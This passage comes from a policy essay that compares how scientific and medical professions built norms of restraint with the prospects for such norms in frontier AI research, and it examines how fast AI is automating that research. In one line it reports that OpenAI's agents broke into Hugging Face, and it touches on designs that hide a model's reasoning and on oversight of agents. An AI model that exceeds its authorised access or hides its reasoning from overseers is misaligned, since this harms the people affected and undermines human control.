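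The guidelines did not bind private companies, so some cities made their own rules. *We've Been Here Before* (Aidinoff and Kaiser) describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, threatened Harvard and MIT with a complete ban. A board that included ordinary residents met twice a week through the autumn of 1976 and questioned the scientists. It called for regular inspections, which the NIH did not require, and the city passed its own rules into law in February 1977. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local regulation around Boston helped the biotechnology industry grow there.

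### The dispute over Asilomar

Many scientists remember Asilomar as proof that they can govern themselves. Hurlbut (2025) calls this memory "near-mythic" in *Taking responsibility*. The scientists have a reasonable case, since the biologists at Asilomar raised the alarm before anyone was hurt and accepted rules that slowed their own research. The epidemics they feared never came, but the danger may have been small from the start, so this doesn't show that the rules prevented any.

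Critics reply that the scientists were protecting their independence. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later admission that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, objected that the meeting had excluded human genetic engineering and possible abuses of the research. He said it dealt with "the means, not the ends". The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises an editorial in *Science* by Shobita Parthasarathy, who thinks Asilomar may have made it harder for scientists to take public concerns seriously.

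Asilomar also did little about weapons. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls the military use of recombinant DNA one of the meeting's most significant but least studied issues. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that a treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month later. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty and sent scientists to Asilomar, but it was secretly starting a huge weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Western governments did not learn the programme's true scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

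The critics are right about what the meeting left out, but the narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. Biologists could agree in four days on how securely to contain a bacterium, but they could not have settled whether anyone should redesign human beings, a question they had no special right to decide. Cambridge supports the critics better, because residents there tightened the scientists' rules without stopping the research.

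The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025 tried to correct the old omissions. They put biological weapons on the agenda and invited social scientists, policymakers and people from poorer countries, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. But the participants in 1975 had committed themselves to a course of action in a single statement, while the 2025 meeting produced 27 "entreaties" (Making Science Public, *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, 2026), which people can ignore without breaking a promise.

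### Research on people

Medical researchers had codes long before most of them changed their behaviour. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 required a subject's consent, and the World Medical Association adopted its own rules in 1964. Two years later Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published 22 examples of research that endangered patients, often without their knowledge. In one study, doctors injected live cancer cells into elderly hospital patients without telling them what the cells were. Beecher found many of his examples in respected journals, so editors and readers had seen the breaches and let them pass.

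Beecher did not name the researchers, and he thought a conscientious investigator protected patients better than any rule. In 1966 the US Public Health Service had already begun requiring committees to review the research it funded. But the same agency had been running the Tuskegee study since 1932, and its doctors had published papers on the untreated men for decades. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the agency, complained internally from 1966. In 1969 a panel made up almost entirely of doctors decided the study should continue. Buxtun eventually told a journalist, and the study ended within months of the first newspaper story in July 1972.

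Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. Under the act, a local review board must approve federally funded research on people before it begins. The board must include at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific, as Aidinoff and Kaiser note. A researcher who wanted to skip consent now had to deceive a committee as well as the patient. The penalty could also fall on his colleagues. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study, the government suspended almost all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University for several days.

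Private companies came under similar rules in 1981, when the Food and Drug Administration required review boards for trials of new drugs, regardless of who paid for them. Companies had a strong reason to comply because they could not sell a drug in the United States without the agency's approval. Nobody knows how many dangerous studies the boards have prevented, and researchers complain about the paperwork. But a norm that doctors had endorsed for a quarter of a century became routine only after a scandal and a threat to their money.

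### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Three years earlier an international summit had said such an attempt would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. That wording was open to interpretation, and He claimed to meet ethical conditions that an American panel had published in 2017. Several American scientists knew something of his plans. Some urged him to stop, but none made the plans public.

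Besides being ostracized, He Jiankui received a three-year prison sentence, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. His punishment probably deterred others who wanted a scientific career, but it may do less to deter people with private money. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a San Francisco start-up backed by Sam Altman was researching embryo editing, although the company said it would not attempt a pregnancy until it had shown the method was safe.

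The most recent attempt at restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that human immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. They asked laboratories not to build one and funders not to pay for it. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had already abandoned her work towards a mirror cell.

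Mirror life was one of the themes at Asilomar in 2025, and researchers discussed it further in Paris and Manchester that year. They found it easier to agree that nobody should make a mirror bacterium than to decide which earlier steps to give up, such as making a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. The warning's early success is encouraging, but it's a weak test of whether competing scientists can agree to hold back. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, no company was about to sell one, and they didn't try to restrict research on mirror molecules for medicines.

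### What restraint would need in AI

The successful cases had several conditions in common, and frontier AI research meets few of them.

| | Fission papers, from 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Research on people, after 1974 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could defect | A small group of physicists | A few laboratories | Thousands of researchers | A few companies in rival countries |
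| Who would notice | Journal editors | Colleagues, on publication | Review boards, before work starts | Mostly the company's own staff |
| What everyone needed | A journal | Federal grants | Grants, or approval to sell a drug | Advanced chips and large data centres |
| Price of waiting | Delayed credit | About seven months | Paperwork and slower studies | Possibly the company's lead |

The condition that most favours a pact in AI is the small number of frontier companies. If each member independently has a 95% chance of keeping a pact, the chance that all of them keep it is 81% with four members but only 13% with forty. The number of frontier companies is closer to four than to forty. However, the physicists' pact left out Germany and the Soviet Union, and an AI pact that left out China would give American companies the same reason to refuse that Joliot had.

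Companies would also have trouble telling whether a rival was keeping its promise. Suppose two of them agree not to train models above a certain size for a year. If one cheats, it gains ground until the other finds out and resumes training. That could take one month, or it could take nine if the cheating is discovered only when the new model goes on sale, and a nine-month lead may be worth more to the company than its reputation. Biologists had less reason to cheat in 1974 because they usually had to publish an experiment to benefit from it, whereas an AI company can profit from a method it never reveals.

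Secrecy makes this worse. AI companies already withhold many of their methods, as Szilard wanted physicists to do. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of GPT-4's training, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. Secrecy may stop a dangerous technique from spreading, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the company has used the technique. Breit's committee avoided the problem by reading papers that the public could not see. An AI pact would need inspectors with similar access, and *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help develop tools for this.

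For AI companies, the closest substitute for a journal or a public funder is the supply of chips. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, found that effective controls on technology tend to focus on physical things, because knowledge is much harder to govern. He suggests that a system like the one for nuclear technology might suit AI if AI poses serious risks, takes great resources to build and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Frontier training currently needs data centres that are hard to hide. Governments could make access to chips depend on inspection, or ban companies that refuse inspection from selling their models, much as American regulators ban the sale of untested drugs. But inspectors can't tell what kind of model a company is training just by counting its chips.

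The hardest condition to meet may be that those who hold back don't lose too much by waiting. The physicists could expect credit for their discoveries, and by 1946 the army was asking to release much of the withheld wartime research (APS News, 2024). An AI company that loses customers during a pause can't win them back by proving that it had the idea first. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, and governments could similarly compensate companies, though at far greater expense. A company would lose more by stopping alone than in a pause that bound all its competitors, which is why Anthropic's promise to pause was so hard to keep.

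An agreement on one narrow practice would require scientists to give up less than a general pause would. The biologists of 1974 postponed particular experiments and carried on with the rest of their research. The proposals by Greenblatt and Balesni to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning are similarly narrow, but companies would have to agree to such a proposal before any of them depended on a design it ruled out. Szilard complained in 1935 that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

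## How long norms take to form, and how long AI research may allow

Most occupations took years to change their conduct after an event convinced them they should, and some took generations. AI companies think they may automate much of their own research within about two years. If they are right, some of the institutions reformers want would start to work only after AI systems had taken over much of the research.

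### How long earlier changes took

In the table, conduct counts as changed once records show that people behaved differently. Where nobody kept such records, it counts as changed once a new practice or reputation was well established.

| Triggering event | First institution | First evidence of changed conduct | Years from event | Years from institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of American doctors, 1840s | AMA and its code, 1847 | Weak medical schools closing, by 1910 | About 65 | 63 |
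| East India Company close to bankruptcy, 1773 | Regulating Act, 1773 | Senior officials' reputation for honesty, early 1800s | About 30 | About 30 |
| Northcote-Trevelyan report, 1854 | Civil Service Commission, 1855 | Open competition the normal route, 1870 | 16 | 15 |
| President Garfield's murder, 1881 | Pendleton Act, 1883 | Fewer delivery errors, late 1880s | About 7 | About 5 |
| Quebec Bridge collapse, 1907 | Iron ring ceremony, 1925 | Nobody has measured any | Unknown | Unknown |
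| Discovery of fission, 1938 | Breit's committee, 1940 | Physicists withholding papers, 1940 | Under 2 | Under 1 |
| Trial of Nazi doctors, 1946–47 | Nuremberg Code, 1947 | Review boards compulsory for federally funded research, 1974 | 27 | 27 |
| Biologists' alarm over recombinant DNA, 1973 | Berg's letter, 1974 | Experiments postponed, 1974 | About 1 | Under 1 |
| Dulles air crash, 1974 | NASA's reporting system, 1976 | Crews reporting mistakes, 1976 | Under 2 | Under 1 |
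| Malpractice crisis in anaesthesia, mid-1970s | Harvard monitoring standards, 1985 | Fewer catastrophic accidents, by 1989 | About 13 | 4 |
| Portland air crash, 1978 | United's crew course, 1981 | Better teamwork in evaluations, about 1990 | About 12 | About 9 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO, 1979 | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, by 1990 | 11 | 11 |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Responsible Care, 1988 | No faster fall in members' pollution by 1996 | None after 12 | None after 8 |

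For the eleven cases with an end date, the median time for a norm to form is about 12 years from the triggering event and 9 from the first institution. These figures are rough, partly because the evidence varies in quality. Engineers counted reactor shutdowns and mail clerks counted misdirected letters, but the evidence from Bengal is mostly what people said about officials. The rows for the British civil service and for research on people give the date when a rule became general, on the assumption that conduct followed. The figures also depend heavily on the starting date. The norm for research on people took 27 years to form counting from the Nuremberg Code, but only two counting from the first newspaper story about the Tuskegee study. Sweden has no row because historians disagree about when its reform began.

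Famous cases are also a biased sample. Historians and reformers mostly write about occupations that changed, and if a norm never took hold in an occupation, there is no end date to include in an average. The American attempt to license software engineers lasted two decades and produced no conduct to measure. A typical attempt at reform therefore probably takes longer than 12 years, if it succeeds at all.

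In each of the three quickest cases, people had to do one specific thing: hold back a paper, postpone an experiment or send in a form. The slowest cases required changing who got the jobs or how people trained for them.

### How anaesthesia became safer

Anaesthetists in the United States changed much faster than American doctors had in the nineteenth century. Their work resembles monitoring an AI training run, because hours of routine can end in a few minutes of danger. John Eichhorn, an anaesthetist who helped write the new rules, reports in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (2020) that into the 1980s some anaesthetists left a patient on a ventilator while they took a break. Others did crosswords, stopping every five minutes or so to look around and write down the vital signs.

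In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues published a study of anaesthetists' mistakes. They asked anaesthetists to describe errors that had harmed or could have harmed a patient, a method psychologists had developed with military pilots. In 47 interviews, the anaesthetists described 359 preventable incidents. Human error played a part in 82% of them, and equipment failure explained only 14%. *The impact of “To Err Is Human” on patient safety in anesthesiology* traces anaesthesia's leading role in patient safety to this study.

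Lawsuits gave anaesthetists a financial reason to act on such research. At Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, anaesthetists made up 3% of the medical faculty but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts. In 1982 the television network ABC broadcast a film about anaesthetic disasters and warned of 6,000 deaths and brain injuries in its title. According to APSF's *ASA Panel Examines Improved Anesthesia Mortality/Morbidity*, Cooper later gave lawyers indirect credit for the improvement in safety because they had caused the economic crisis that led to the research.

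Ellison Pierce, president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) in 1984, worried most about doctors putting breathing tubes into the oesophagus by mistake and noticing too late that the patient was getting no oxygen. He started a national committee on standards, and in 1985 he became the first president of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF).

Harvard's hospitals adopted compulsory monitoring standards in the same year. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reports that the committee had expected doctors to resist, but they didn't. In October 1986 the ASA adopted national standards based on Harvard's. The national standards required qualified staff to stay in the room throughout an operation, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, watch the patient's breathing and circulation continually, and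 use an alarm that sounded if the ventilator came loose. At first the ASA only encouraged the use of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, because many hospitals hadn't bought them yet. It made them compulsory in 1989.

Both committees deliberately wrote "standards of care" instead of guidelines. A doctor who ignored a standard and injured a patient could expect to lose in court. Most anaesthetists already did much of what the standards required, so the rules mainly forced the others to do the same.

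The first results came quickly. *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989) reported that Harvard's insurer had seen no catastrophic accident during surgery in about 280,000 anaesthetics since August 1985. Another Massachusetts insurer had received 27 major claims for lack of oxygen in the 18 months to the end of 1986, and none in 1988. Premiums at Harvard's insurer fell by a third in one year. According to Eichhorn, the Harvard anaesthetists' premiums fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991.

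It is less certain that the standards caused this. APSF's *Good News and Bad News on Safety* (1987) mentions signs from several earlier years that accidents were already declining. Pierce gave the standards and the new monitors considerable credit, but called the causes "hotly debated" and listed better training, better practitioners and a growing interest in managing risk as alternatives. Catastrophes were also too rare for a few good years to prove much. An analysis Eichhorn published in 1989 found eleven among about a million healthy patients. At that rate, one would expect three in 280,000 anaesthetics, and there would be none about 5% of the time by chance alone.

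Eichhorn says that a controlled trial of monitoring as a whole would have been unethical. Jakob Møller and colleagues (1993) did test one part of it, by randomly assigning 20,802 patients, most of them in Denmark, to surgery with or without a pulse oximeter. Doctors with oximeters noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but the researchers found no difference in deaths. Even a trial of this size could easily have missed a benefit, since so few patients die from anaesthesia.

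Estimates of the long-term fall in deaths also vary widely. *Pediatric Anesthesia Specialty Societies and Multi-Institutional Collaborations* reports that deaths from anaesthesia fell about fivefold, from one in 2,500 fifty years earlier to one in 13,000 afterwards. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites a review that claimed a twentyfold fall, from one in 10,000 to one in 200,000, but notes that the review gave no test of statistical significance. Anaesthesia almost certainly did become safer, because insurers would have been unlikely to cut premiums otherwise. The standards probably sped up a change that was already under way.

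AI companies could copy the standards' first rule almost word for word by requiring someone with the authority to stop a training run to be on duty whenever their agents are working. But they lack an insurer like the one whose bills got Harvard's attention. The anaesthetists' reform also moved quickly from Harvard's standards to national ones after a decade of lawsuits and research.

### How quickly new staff replace old

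An occupation that teaches a norm only to its recruits has to wait for them to replace their elders. Suppose that a share *a* of the workforce leaves each year, and that the workforce grows by a share *g*. After one year, 1 − *a* of the original staff remain in a workforce 1 + *g* times as large. After *t* years, newcomers make up this share of the total:

1 − ((1 − *a*)/(1 + *g*))^*t*

In a settled profession where 5% of members leave each year and numbers stay constant, newcomers make up half the profession after about 13.5 years. At a company where each year 15% of staff leave and the workforce grows by 50%, newcomers make up half the staff after about 15 months and 68% after two years. OpenAI grew much faster than that after November 2023. If 15% of its staff also left each year, newcomers made up about 86% of its workforce two years later.

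Growth like this can spread a norm or dilute it. Imagine that 80% of the original staff at the second company would report a dangerous fault just before a launch. If only 30% of the newcomers would, the share among all staff falls to 46% within two years. If the company trains the newcomers so well that 95% of them would, the share rises to 90%. In a settled profession, either change would take much longer.

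The formula gives everyone equal weight, regardless of influence. The original staff probably run most of the teams, and the evidence from police officers and medical students suggests that newcomers copy the people around them. A fast-growing company would therefore have to reach its managers as well as its recruits.

### When AI may do most AI research

Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* that OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 20 months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. If that attack turns out to be the triggering event for frontier AI, and AI researchers then take the median 12 years to change, their new norms will take hold in 2038.

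Such a target does not seem absurd, given Anthropic's own figures. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. The share had been below 1% in February. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that Claude did this work under human supervision and that the company used its own models to rate who had led what.

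AI can do a larger share of the work without making progress faster. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). The company was less confident of this than before because its models had begun to reach the maximum scores on its tests.

On 5 November METR published the results of an eleven-week assessment inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with benchmark scores growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, published by 80,000 Hours, reports that METR attributed most of the extra speed to AI, with a best guess of about 80%. (RSI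 stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already met this second threshold.

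The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said that publishing the details could help others speed up too. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis, ETV Bharat reports in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

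The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling *L* alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both *L* and *C* doubles its speed. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly had more ideas would buy more computing power to test them, and that this would bring AI's share of the speed-up below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, which is separate from the computing power available for experiments.

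The same formula casts doubt on how productive Anthropic's staff say they are. Those who used its best internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If AI did that for all of Anthropic's researchers, progress would be nearly four times as fast even without extra computing power.

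OpenAI's figures are more mixed. In October, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13% (OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)). But researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of a broad index of model capabilities. The research group Epoch AI puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, so the rate of progress on the index is nowhere near doubling.

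Forecasts of when people will stop doing most of the research differ by two decades.

| Forecaster | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, extending Anthropic's trend | Claude leads the company's research, then does nearly all of it | Mid-2027, then late 2027 |
| OpenAI (a target) | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | AI can do all of a frontier company's coding | Medians of about 2028 and 2030 |
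| Forecasting Research Institute's panels | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2047 (superforecasters) and 2050 (experts) |

Todd's extrapolation, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, assumes that a trend lasting a few months will continue through the hardest parts of the work. OpenAI has an interest in sounding confident. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave their dates in April 2026, before METR's findings. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), are for a much harder achievement, and the median forecasters assumed it would happen before 2100. AI could take over AI research long before it could replace the best lawyers and accountants, so these dates are a poor guide to how long researchers have. The earlier dates are more relevant,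 but nobody has a record of successfully forecasting this kind of change.

### What people will still decide

Human researchers still supply most of the important ideas at OpenAI. Researchers in safety monitoring and the later stages of training credited people with every central idea behind the company's two latest models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Some researchers on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas for the newer model in conversation with an AI agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

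People do a much smaller share of the routine work. By October the typical OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day. A researcher who also works eight hours contributes about 15% of the combined hours. A safety norm for this researcher has to cover which tasks she delegates, what she checks before relying on the results, and what she does when an agent breaks a rule. The Hyatt Regency ruling is a precedent for holding one person responsible for work that others did.

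Checking agents' work will become harder as the number of agents grows. By mid-October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 16 at once. A researcher who spent a full working day on review would have at most half an hour for each agent's day of work. In OpenAI's breakdown by task, the agents' best result was 79%, for monitoring training runs, a job in which a person might have noticed something dangerous. A company that hands this job to agents needs to decide which alarms must still reach a person, because a norm of speaking up doesn't help if nobody learns of the danger.

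Automation may also weaken how people learn norms. In one OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. If companies hire fewer junior researchers as a result, fewer people will learn by watching senior ones. Researchers would also lose bargaining power. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

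Large-scale wrongdoing used to need many willing people, as it did at Volkswagen. An executive with capable AI agents might need only a few. The standards of the people who control the agents would then matter more, and so would the rules that researchers train into the models, such as which requests to refuse. Researchers can set those rules as long as they still do the training, though nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will follow them.

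### What could act in time

Some mechanisms need only a decision by a few executives, while others need a law or a generation of recruits.

| Time needed | Mechanisms | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Months | Someone on duty who can stop a run; automatic shutdowns; a limit on designs that hide a model's reasoning; clear rules for talking to auditors; outside evaluators inside companies; joint pledges by staff | Executives' consent, or pressure from staff they can't replace |
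| A few years | Whistleblower laws; confidential reporting of incidents; inspections by peers; shared insurance; licences for whoever approves a frontier model | Legislators, and a regulator with real powers |
| Decades | Control over training and entry; a code that members learn from teachers and senior colleagues; careers that don't depend on one employer | A lasting need for human researchers |

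Some measures have already produced results within months. METR's assessment took eleven weeks. At OpenAI, the time that staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, as the company hired people and moved others into that work. *Pacing the Frontier* gathered more than a thousand names within hours. But measures that depend on executives can be dropped just as quickly. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause after less than two and a half years.

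Laws take longer, though not always by much. NASA began collecting pilots' reports 16 months after the Dulles crash, and the utilities founded INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been before Congress since May 2025 and has not passed. Licensing would probably take even longer, because someone would have to write standards after the law passed. Psychiatrists needed six years to write their manual. A law could save time by licensing only the few people who give final approval to frontier models.

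A full profession modeled on medicine would almost certainly come too late if OpenAI meets its target, but it would still be worth having if the target slips by ten or twenty years. The quick measures are useful on either timetable, so companies and legislators have good reason to start with them.

Reformers can also speed up the slower changes by preparing for them. Campaigners for an American merit system had a bill ready when Garfield was shot, and it became law 18 months later. If someone has already written a detailed plan for inspecting AI companies or licensing the people who approve their models, it might also pass quickly after a serious accident.
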